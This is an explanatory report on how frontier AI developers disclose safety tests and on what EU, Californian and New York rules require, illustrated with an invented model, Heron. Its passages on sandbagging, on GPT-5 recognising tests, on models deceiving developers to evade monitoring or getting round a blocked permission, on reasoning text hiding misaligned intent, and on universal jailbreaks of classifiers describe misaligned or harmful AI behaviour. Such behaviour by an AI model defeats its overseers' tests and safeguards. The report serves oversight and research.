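None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far their training data overlapped with their tests. OpenAI had disclosed some of this information for GPT-4 in 2023, which suggests developers can provide it. Disclosure was still uneven in 2026, when Anthropic said much more about the overlap for Mythos Preview than OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

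Wan and colleagues argue that the wide spread in scores comes from companies' choices, since IBM was able to disclose almost everything, including the cost of its Granite model, about $10 million. As in 2023, this argument is weaker for data and computing power than for test methods. The companies thought to use the most computing power also disclosed the least about it.

### A standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests

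The index can show whether a company published a risk test, but readers also need to know how the company ran it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out what developers should report about tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. They came from METR, SecureBio, Stanford and GovAI or worked independently, and they took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

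STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test addresses, how the test was built and graded, how the model's capabilities were elicited, how the model performed, how its performance compares with that of humans, and how the results were interpreted. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement and a whole point for meeting the fuller one. All the information has to be in the model report itself, so a developer can't satisfy a criterion by citing someone else's paper. The first version covers only benchmarks, not trials that measure how much a model helps people carry out a task.

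STREAM measures how fully a developer describes its tests, so that outsiders have enough information to notice bad design. A developer could earn every point by fully describing a badly designed test, so a high score does not mean that the tests were good or that the model is safe.

In the second study, Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed of their time: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the three researchers scored most tests independently, all three settled disagreements together, and they sent their judgements to the companies for comment. The results are better read as a list of gaps than as a grade, because all three researchers had helped write STREAM and the companies had written their reports before it existed. The cases also show why McCaslin and colleagues ask for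 each item in STREAM.

A developer should say whether it tested the model it released and which safeguards were on. Safeguards can lower a score because a refusal counts as a wrong answer, even if the model could have answered correctly. An attacker may later find a way around the refusal. McCaslin and colleagues want tests both with and without safeguards. They mention an OpenAI model that scored higher with its safeguards on in two tests, so a developer cannot assume that the version without them shows the maximum risk.

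At a minimum, the developer must list its elicitation methods: how it prompted the model, whether it took the best of several answers, and what tools and scaffold it provided. For full credit, it must describe these methods in detail, with limits on time or text and, if possible, example prompts. The phrase "custom fine-tuning" gives little information unless the developer also describes the training data. None of the three reports gave full details of elicitation.

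**Sample size and scoring.** Readers need the number of questions, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty to tell a real difference between two models from chance. The form of the questions also matters. In OpenAI's o3 report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder form in which the model must find all the correct answers. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. The easier form had probably hidden an improvement in the ability the test was meant to track.

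A model's score of 60 per cent could be alarming or trivial, depending on how human experts do on the same test. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores for the same six tests and found that Gemini beat the experts on three and was plausibly level with them on the others. The virology comparison is uneven because the experts had taken the harder form of the test. This is why reports that follow STREAM should also state who the experts were, how long they had, what they could look up and whether they were paid to do well. If experts make little effort, their scores are low and the model looks more dangerous than it is.

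A developer that decides what its results mean only after seeing them can nearly always find a reassuring interpretation. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want developers to state which results would lead to a different conclusion, and to register this with a credible outsider before seeing the results. None of the three reports stated such conditions concretely.

Readers can also judge the process by how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and by whether the report includes a sample question with its answer. Companies have sometimes given safety teams only hours or days. Anthropic reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without giving an example, so readers could not tell whether the questions called for simple recall or difficult planning.

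Reed and colleagues found that, across the three reports, at least one developer had at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria they counted, and none had met the other seven. On its best-reported test, OpenAI at least partly met only 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19. Each company could therefore improve its reporting a good deal by copying the others.

Developers have a good reason to leave out details that would help people build weapons. STREAM lets them do so without losing points if they give the details to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Anthropic later did something similar when it decided to show reviewers the uncut Mythos Preview report.

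### The same result, reported twice

Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from the first section, tests it on virology and publishes this sentence:

> Heron scored 50 per cent on a virology test, below human experts, and does not provide meaningful help with biological weapons.

A report much closer to STREAM might read:

> We tested Heron's final checkpoint of 23 July, the version we released, with its content filters switched off. The test has 120 multiple-choice questions about failed laboratory experiments, and two virologists from outside the company checked the answers. We ran the whole test once, with web search and the best of four prompts that we had tried on separate practice questions. Heron refused no questions and answered 60 correctly, or 50 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 41 to 59). Twelve virologists with doctorates averaged 55 per cent (interval: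 47 to 63). They had eight hours, web access and a bonus for high scores. On 1 July we told the UK AI Security Institute that we would rule out expert-level ability only if Heron's whole interval fell below the experts' average. The interval extends to 59 per cent, above the experts' 55, so we cannot rule out expert-level ability. We had the results three weeks before release.

The scores are the same, but the second version no longer supports the reassuring conclusion of the first. Readers can check the interval with a standard approximation:

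$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the share of correct answers and $n$ is the number of questions. With $\hat{p} = 0.5$ and $n = 120$, the margin is about 9 percentage points either way, so Heron could be slightly better than the experts on questions of this type. With the same score on 480 questions, the margin would be about 4.5 points. The upper end of the interval would then be just below 55 per cent, so the developer could have ruled out expert-level ability by its own rule.

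An outside reader can now also criticise the rule for treating the experts' average as exact, although twelve people give only a rough estimate. The reader might ask for more experts, a second run or a harder form of the test. The first version omits the details needed to raise these points.

### What evaluators should disclose and withhold

STREAM mainly addresses developers' reports, but outside evaluators and governments also publish test results. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out principles for all of them. The Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote it for an international network of government bodies that work on AI testing. Under these principles, evaluators should state the purpose of a test and the kind of use it represents, describe the method, identify the model version and its settings, and explain the limits of the result.

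The advice on uncertainty gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for which the 95 per cent confidence interval is 74 to 89 per cent. If a rival scores 87, the intervals overlap, and there may be no statistical reason to call the rival better. Many public rankings of models depend on differences of about this size.

Under the Canadian principles, evaluators should also disclose conflicts of interest, including their relationship with the developer. This would matter for a test like METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, where OpenAI had to approve the published text. STREAM includes questions about the developer's role in creating and grading a test, but its summary checklist has no general question about the evaluator's ties to the developer.

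Under the principles, evaluators should be as open as possible by default, except about dangerous content, methods of defeating safeguards, and test questions that could end up in training data. A developer might get the details of a weakness in order to fix it, and a government body might get them under controls, while the public gets only a general description. ISED Canada thinks evaluators may have to hold back a large part of a test, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. Evaluators can still publish the sample question that STREAM calls for, since a single question reveals little of the test.

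### Promises about what would count as dangerous

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised safety frameworks, which might show which test results would have changed a developer's mind. Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve frameworks that companies had published, scoring each company from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. One researcher scored each area first, and two others reviewed all the scores.

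Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18. A company that adopted the best provision any competitor had written for each criterion would score 54 per cent, so, as with the test reports, companies could make much of the improvement without new ideas. But that company would score only 39 per cent on analysing risks, which suggests that no developer has worked out a good method for this.

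The weakest parts are the ones a reader of test results needs most. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, or said that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development. Even with complete test results, an outsider can't use such wording to predict what the company will do, or to show afterwards that it broke a promise.

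Stelling and colleagues gave these low scores against a benchmark they chose to be demanding for a young industry. They judged only what the frameworks contained, so a company could score badly despite careful practices it had not documented, or score well on promises it ignored. They checked whether a company had set a threshold, not whether the threshold was sensible. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third, as they disclose. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that they had scored.

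Companies can also change a framework after they know how their models perform. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them. xAI released the model in July 2025. In August, it removed those thresholds from the final framework and published the model card.

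## 2025 and 2026: what laws and government agreements require, and by when

No law set a deadline for the safety reports that Google, OpenAI and xAI published late or skipped in 2025. The European Union's AI Act has covered new general-purpose models only since 2 August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Both laws require developers to report on their models by fixed dates, and developers that don't can face fines. But much of this information goes only to regulators, and developers can often withhold problems in a model's training until release.

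### Notice and documentation under the AI Act

A developer's first duty under the AI Act can fall due before training begins. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning the large-scale risks of the most capable models, if training it takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Developers can estimate the number of operations from their training plans, as they could under Biden's 2023 order, so they should usually notify the Commission before training starts.

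A developer can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, and the developer can then ask for a reassessment only after six months and with new evidence. Officials learn from the notification that a powerful model exists, but probably little about its design or behaviour.

Developers provide design information later, using the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which covers a model's architecture, data sources, training methods, computing power and energy use. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can see the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and the amount of training computation to two significant figures. National authorities see only a range for the number of parameters and an order of magnitude for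 the computation. Companies that build products on the model get the same parameter range, but no figure for computation and no explanation of why the developer made its main design choices.

The form would give outside evaluators little detail even if they could see it. The recommended length is 20 words for the architecture, 400 for the training process and 200 for the reasons behind the main choices. Developers should describe what the training optimises the model for, but they could do so without saying whether reward code had access to the reasoning text. They should also describe how they obtained their training and test data, but no field covers overlap between the training data and public benchmarks. The form has no field for test results either.

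Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), a developer has documentation ready when its model goes on the EU market and sends parts of it to the AI Office only on request. Each request must state its legal basis and cover only what officials strictly need. Companies building on the model receive the parts meant for them without having to ask, and the developer answers their further questions within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. The developer keeps old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's launch. The chapter encourages developers to publish this information but does not require it.

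According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed separate duties for high-risk AI systems.

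### The Model Report

The Commission published the Code of Practice, which includes the documentation form, on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote it, including Markus Anderljung, a co-author of Kolt's 2024 reporting proposal. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act and find another way to show that they do. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the full code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

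The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories agree to send the AI Office a Model Report, a confidential safety report on each such model. In it they outline the model's architecture, training method and data, and explain how people have used the model so far, including to develop or test other models. They explain in detail why they consider the risks acceptable and what conditions would invalidate this reasoning. They also say whether outside evaluators influenced the decision to go ahead.

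The requirements for test results fill many of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found in public reports. A signatory must include all results relevant to the model's systemic risks, so a developer that ran a test ten times and reported only the best run would break its commitment. It must also explain how it scored each test and elicited the model's abilities, and compare scores across versions of the model and with human scores where these exist. For each relevant test, it must attach at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random selection stops a developer from picking flattering examples, but the Office has to trust that the developer drew the samples at random.

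Two other parts of the report could reveal training problems. In one, signatories describe the limits of their safeguards, for example if training against bad behaviour makes later instances harder to spot. In the other, they report developments that affect how well safeguards work in general, such as a chain of thought that people find harder to read. An error like the one Anthropic disclosed, where reward code could see the reasoning text, arguably belongs in one of these parts. Neither explicitly mentions such errors, so a developer could decide that its error was too small to include.

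The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the EU market. A signatory may take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it promptly sends an interim report. The interim report must contain the justification for going ahead and any developments that affect risks more widely, but the full test results can come later. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 16 business days after launch, which would have missed even the extended deadline by a day. The card was also much less detailed than a Model Report.

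Signatories may redact the report only where national security law requires it. They update it when they have reason to think their justification no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident or further training. If they have deliberately changed the model, they finish updating the report before releasing the change. Otherwise, they should finish within a "reasonable amount of time" and send the update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally, so a slow approval could considerably delay when the office receives it. For their most capable models, signatories also send an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable model will replace it within a month.

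The Code requires less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the developer has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the developer must know of no other reason to expect more risk. The developer can then skip outside evaluation and a public summary, but it must still justify the comparison to the AI Office in a Model Report. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025 for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card.

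Independent researchers may see only a summary of the Model Report. Signatories publish this summary "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove commercially sensitive material and details that would weaken safeguards if disclosed. The Code sets no date for publication.

### Outside evaluators and the 20-day provision

Signatories must arrange for qualified outside evaluators to test any model with systemic risk before release, unless the model falls under the lighter regime or an early search finds nobody suitable. If the search fails, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risks. Evaluators must not depend on the developer financially or be under its control when they reach conclusions. The developer must give them adequate access, information, time and resources.

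The information evaluators receive can include relevant training data, test sets and earlier results. Their access can include the model's chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards. The European Commission gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. Evaluators need this time to design or adapt a test, fix its faults, run it and analyse the results. The figure matches AEF-1's estimate of what evaluators often need, but because it is only an example, a developer can argue that less time was enough.

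The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A developer can meet this standard by following best practice (what other developers accept as best), using the state of the art, or taking a more innovative approach. These options can differ greatly, and Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code does not specify what appropriate access means in practice. They also report that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo, an outside evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra in 2026. Neither case proves a breach, since the Code gives 20 days as an example and not a minimum, but both periods were far shorter than that.

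Evaluators can check some of what a developer tells the AI Office. The developer describes the access and resources it gave evaluators, or has them send this information directly to the Office when it submits the Model Report. It also attaches any available evaluator reports, as far as confidentiality allows, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. An official could notice if a developer described two days of limited access as a thorough outside test.

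After release, signatories offer free access to an adequate number of independent evaluators. They can test the most capable version on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and read both versions' reasoning text if it is available. Signatories publish their criteria for choosing applicants and may not train on the test questions without permission. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow rules such as protecting user data and not deliberately disrupting the service. In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues had asked for similar protection for all good-faith researchers, but the Code guarantees it only to those the developer accepts.

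Under the Code, a developer can delay publication of an evaluator's findings for at most 30 business days after learning of them, unless publishing would materially increase the risk or there is a similarly exceptional reason. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release, OpenAI could legally have blocked publication of some conclusions indefinitely under its agreement with METR. The 30-business-day limit does not clearly cover such agreements, because it appears among the Code's terms for testing after release.

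### What the Commission can demand

Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the Commission to send developers binding requests for information, test their models and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine developers for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests, which gives them a much stronger reason to be accurate than the voluntary pledges of 2023 did.

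*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how officials can get access to a model. The European Commission must specify the technical means and the time limit, and the access must suit the purpose of the test. Access can cover source code, the model's weights and the computers that run it, up to everything the developer's own employees can use. The developer must not impose limits that materially hinder the test.

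The Commission can also require the developer to stop logging the Commission's access where this is necessary to keep a test confidential. Bucknall and colleagues noted that evaluators often have to send secret questions through the developer's servers. With logging off, officials could use private questions to check a benchmark score without giving the developer material for its next training run.

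When it appoints outside experts, the Commission considers whether they share owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. These checks protect independence, but they may count against people with recent experience testing unreleased models, who often gained it by working with developers. The regulation requires the Commission to consider such contracts but does not ban experts who have had them.

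In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a violation. A developer has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings that could lead to a fine. The Commission can reopen a closed case if it finds that it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

### American state laws

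California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Before or when releasing a new or substantially modified model, the developer must publish a transparency report that covers matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also include in the report summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

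A delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now probably break California's SB 53 if the model's training passed the law's threshold. But the law requires only summaries, and does not explicitly require developers to report sample sizes, elicitation methods or human scores. A report published on time could therefore still have most of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer proposes in writing. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what developers should disclose about internal use, so one company might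 tell officials how long its models work without human direction while another leaves this out.

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risks, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Readers then know that something is missing, and investigators can later compare the redacted and full versions.

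California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01 per cent of revenue, while the EU could fine it about $300 million. SB 53 also has no routine procedure for checking a developer's reports against its records, so a false statement may come to light only if an employee or an outside tester notices it.

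New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows SB 53 but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois's SB 315 concerns annual audits, which could provide the check on company records that SB 53 lacks. But yearly audits wouldn't guarantee that anyone looks at a model before release. Heron, the invented model from the first section, goes from plan to launch in 32 weeks, so its whole development could fall between two audits. Auditors would be better placed to determine whether a developer's reports over the past year were true.

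Two California bills address who checks AI systems. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would let people report auditors' misconduct. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certified developers would gain a defence against some injury claims, which could attract companies that would otherwise refuse outside scrutiny. However, certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient.

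### Incidents and near misses

Legal deadlines are shortest after a serious incident. Under the EU Code, the deadline depends on the type of harm and is counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights, and ten for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The first report describes the harm and the events that led to it, as far as the developer knows. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days after that.

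California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's limit is 72 hours. California's definition includes some events that have harmed nobody. For example, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This could happen during internal use, so the state might hear about it months before the model's release.

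Many warning signs do not meet these definitions. The EU Code defines a near miss as a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. Signatories consider near misses in their risk assessments but have no separate deadline for reporting them.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues that voluntary channels generally suit such events better than mandatory reporting. If the law covers too many events, officials may miss the serious ones among many minor reports. Companies may also share less with each other if sharing creates a duty to report to a regulator. The Forum adds that early deadlines lead to unreliable reports if the reports must include a full analysis of causes, a problem the EU Code avoids by leaving that analysis for later.

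The Forum's own channel for sharing information between companies began with an agreement in March 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the pilot. They share information about weaknesses in models, such as ways around safeguards; threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Recipients may use it only for safety and security, for example to design tests or improve defences. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

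Kolt and colleagues proposed a similar exchange between developers, but theirs would also have given the information to governments and independent experts. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements in safety and security, but gives no examples that outsiders could check. It plans to admit more companies and explore sharing information with governments. Until governments are included, a developer's main competitors could know about a near miss that no regulator knows about.

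### Voluntary testing by governments

In the United States, federal testing before release has depended on agreements with developers since 2024. President Trump's order of June 2026 encourages developers to give 30 days of access. If these are calendar days, they include 20 to 22 weekdays, about as long as the EU Code's example. Developers can offer a week, or no access, without violating the order. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, so it is not yet binding.

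British testing is voluntary too, so companies decide which models to offer, in what form and for how long. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart non-public versions of their safety classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. Government testers found several ways to defeat the classifiers, including universal jailbreaks, which work against many kinds of request. Officials could not have learned this from a written report. The companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

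### The regimes compared

| Regime | Trigger | Recipient | Content | Deadline | Check on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act notification | Training above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, reached or expected | European Commission | Evidence about the threshold | Two weeks | Information requests and fines |
| EU model documentation | Model goes on the EU market | AI Office on request; companies building on the model | Design, data, computing power, energy | Ready at launch | Fines for misleading answers to binding requests |
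| EU Model Report | Model with systemic risk goes on the EU market | AI Office | Reasons for proceeding, test results, safeguards | Launch, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Evaluators' reports; the Commission's own tests |
| EU incident reports | Serious harm or security breach | AI Office; national authorities where relevant | Harm, events, response | 2 to 15 days | Follow-up reports with causes |
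| SB 53 public report | New or substantially modified model | Public | Uses; for large developers, risk assessments | At or before release | Penalties for false statements |
| SB 53 internal-use summary | Risk assessment of internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Summary of the assessment | Every three months, or another agreed schedule | Penalties for false statements |
| SB 53 incident report | Critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | Description of the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Penalties for violations |
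| RAISE Act incident report | Safety incident | New York State | Description of the incident | 72 hours, from 2027 | Penalties for violations |
| US and UK government testing | Agreement with the developer | Government testers | Access to the model | As agreed; 30 days encouraged in the US | Testers see results themselves |
| Frontier Model Forum channel | A member decides to share | Other member companies | Weaknesses, threats, dangerous capabilities | None stated | None stated |

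### Heron's release under these rules

Suppose that Heron's developer is a large American company that has signed the EU Code and releases the model in Europe and the United States on the same day, 23 August 2027. Pre-training runs for 91 days on 40,000 chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is:

$$40{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 91 \times 86{,}400 \approx 3.1 \times 10^{26}$$

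This is above both the EU's and California's thresholds. Heron passes the EU threshold on the third day of pre-training. The developer has known this would happen since it settled the plan on 11 January, so it must notify the Commission by 25 January, a week before pre-training starts.

| Date | What the developer owes regulators | What independent researchers see |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2027 | Notification to the Commission | Perhaps Heron's name, once the Commission adds it to its public list of such models |
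| 15 July | Report to New York, if getting round the blocked permission on 12 July counts as a safety incident | Nothing |
| 27 July | Report to California, if it counts as a critical safety incident | Nothing specific; California publishes anonymous annual totals |
| 23 August | Model Report, or an interim version, to the AI Office | California's transparency report; perhaps a summary of the Model Report |
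| 13 September | Full Model Report, if the developer used the 15-day delay | Nothing new |
| 30 September | Quarterly summary on internal use to California | Nothing |
| 23 February 2028 | Updated Model Report, unless an exception applies | Perhaps an updated summary |

The table has no row for the error of 14 June, when engineers find that reward code could read Heron's reasoning text. The error is probably not an incident under any of these rules, because it has harmed nobody and did not involve the model deceiving its developer. The developer may reasonably include it in the Model Report, but that is not due until 23 August, ten weeks after the discovery and eight weeks after staff began using the model. The AI Office has known about Heron since January and could ask about its training earlier, but officials would have to think of a question that would bring up the error.

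The developer may have to report the event of 12 July to a regulator before release. If Heron deceived the developer to get around the block, and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer must report it to California by 27 July. If Heron found a route that engineers had left open, the developer could treat the event as a near miss and mention it in the Model Report six weeks later. It could tell competitors the same week if it belonged to the Frontier Model Forum.

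California's summary on internal use may also come too late for anyone to use it to argue for limits on staff access before the launch. If the developer files at the end of each quarter and finishes its assessment in July, the state receives the summary on 30 September, 38 days after the public release.

Outside evaluators begin work on 9 August and have ten business days, half the period in the EU Code's example. The developer would have to justify this period as appropriate, perhaps by arguing that the evaluators reused tests they had built for an earlier model. That would be harder if the evaluators had to develop new tests or did not know about the error of 14 June.

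An independent researcher without an agreement gets access to the Californian report and the public version of Heron on 23 August. She could then apply under the EU Code to test the version with the fewest safeguards. If the developer accepts her and she reports a serious flaw on 20 September, the developer can normally delay her publication until 1 November, ten weeks after the release.

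## August 2025 to June 2026: written assurances and outside reviews of a developer's case

Regulators in Europe and California now receive developers' accounts of their models but have few routine ways to check those accounts. Between August 2025 and June 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR tried two methods that bring an outsider closer to the evidence. It asked developers to confirm in writing particular facts about a model, and it reviewed Anthropic's arguments, including the confidential parts, that its models posed little risk. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access to their models.

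### GPT-5 and the first checklist

METR tested GPT-5 for three weeks and published its report on 7 August 2025. OpenAI summarised the results in the model's system card. METR thought it unlikely that GPT-5 could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, sabotage their work, mislead them about its abilities, or copy itself and survive outside human control. METR measured GPT-5's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes (95% confidence interval: 65 minutes to 4.5 hours), in line with the long-term trend.

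These results would mean little if GPT-5 had been sandbagging (doing badly in tests on purpose). METR could read the model's reasoning text in some of the assessments. It used a monitor built on o4-mini, another OpenAI model, to check 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. But when METR's staff read some of the text, they found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised a test and changed its approach in response. In one run, GPT-5 correctly identified METR's task by name. If training had taught the model to leave such thoughts out of its reasoning text, the monitor would have found nothing whether or not GPT-5 was sandbagging.

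METR asked OpenAI to complete an assurance checklist, which listed statements about the model's development for the company to confirm. The system card groups examples of OpenAI's answers under three assumptions that METR wanted to make.

| METR's assumption | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| Training did not encourage GPT-5 to hide information or distort the tests | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or put direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
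| GPT-5 is not much better at sandbagging or sabotage than earlier models | METR's results fit the growth in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), and the reasoning text should be as easy to monitor as METR assumed |
| METR's results agree with OpenAI's own evidence | OpenAI knew of no evidence against METR's main results and no technique that would drastically improve performance |

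According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), these answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, said it had redacted the public report, removing details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts of reasoning text, and context about an interim report sent to OpenAI on 1 August. He added that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions. The exact wording of an assurance still matters, because "no direct training pressure" does not rule out indirect pressure, and a reader who sees only a summary can't tell whether METR asked about that too.

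The answers also came late. METR pointed out that the best time to act on any serious risk it found would already have passed, because the dangers it was assessing could arise from internal use of the model or theft of its weights. It wanted developers to make such assessments before or during training, with enough margin to cover further development. Its conclusions about GPT-5 allowed for another improvement about as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

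### What a developer has to confirm

METR published a detailed checklist two months later, in the appendix to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each statement and briefly explain its answer. METR could not publish the answers. The right-hand column below gives the conclusion an evaluator could no longer draw if the statement were false.

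| What the developer confirms | What an evaluator could no longer conclude |
|---|---|
| It did not train or modify the model to quietly weaken its autonomy or AI research skills | A low score reflects a lack of ability that further training could not easily restore |
| It has told METR about any surprising features that matter to the risks, such as learning during use or a notepad shared by many copies | The tested system is as capable as the one the company can use |
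| The model does too little computation between visible pieces of text for complex hidden reasoning | Complex plans would show up in the reasoning text |
| It knows no reason why the reasoning text would look misleadingly clear, faithful or innocent | Clean reasoning text is evidence of harmless intent |
| The reasoning text comes from pre-training and reinforcement learning on results, and nobody has summarised or altered it | The text is a direct record of the model's written reasoning |
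| Training did not directly reward reasoning text for being readable or winning human approval | Reasonable-sounding text is more than a style that trainers rewarded |
| Training did not directly penalise reasoning text for mentioning deception, cheating or other misaligned behaviour | A model that never mentions deception is probably not planning any |
| It has not found the text less readable or faithful than other models' | Monitoring that works on other models should work on this one |
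| It has never seen the model sandbag, even at earlier checkpoints, and ran monitoring that should have caught this | The model tried its best in the tests |
| It knows no unusual reason why the test results would mislead | Normal allowances for error are large enough |
| It has withheld nothing else that researchers would need to estimate the upper limit of dangerous autonomous abilities | The evaluator's upper limit takes account of all the important evidence |
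| METR has enough access and information to match roughly the best performance seen inside the company | The best score in METR's tests is close to the model's real best |
| It knows of no abilities that require tools, settings or techniques METR lacks | A task that defeats the model in METR's tests would also defeat it inside the company |
| METR's access shows the raw reasoning text | METR would see a suspicious passage if the model wrote one |

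If one of these conclusions no longer holds, the model is not necessarily dangerous. If training had penalised any mention of deception, for example, METR could still argue that the model was too unreliable to carry out a complicated plan. It could not make that argument if the company had also held back a technique that made the model much more capable.

Several statements cover only what the developer knows, so a developer that has looked less carefully can honestly confirm more of them. The statement on sandbagging avoids this problem by also requiring monitoring that should have caught any sandbagging.

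The checklist would have revealed the error that let reward code read the reasoning text of Heron, the invented model, because the developer couldn't have confirmed that rewards in reinforcement learning had been based only on results. But internal use began on 28 June, so evaluators who sent the checklist on 9 August would have learned of the error too late to argue for limits beforehand.

### Anthropic opens its argument to review

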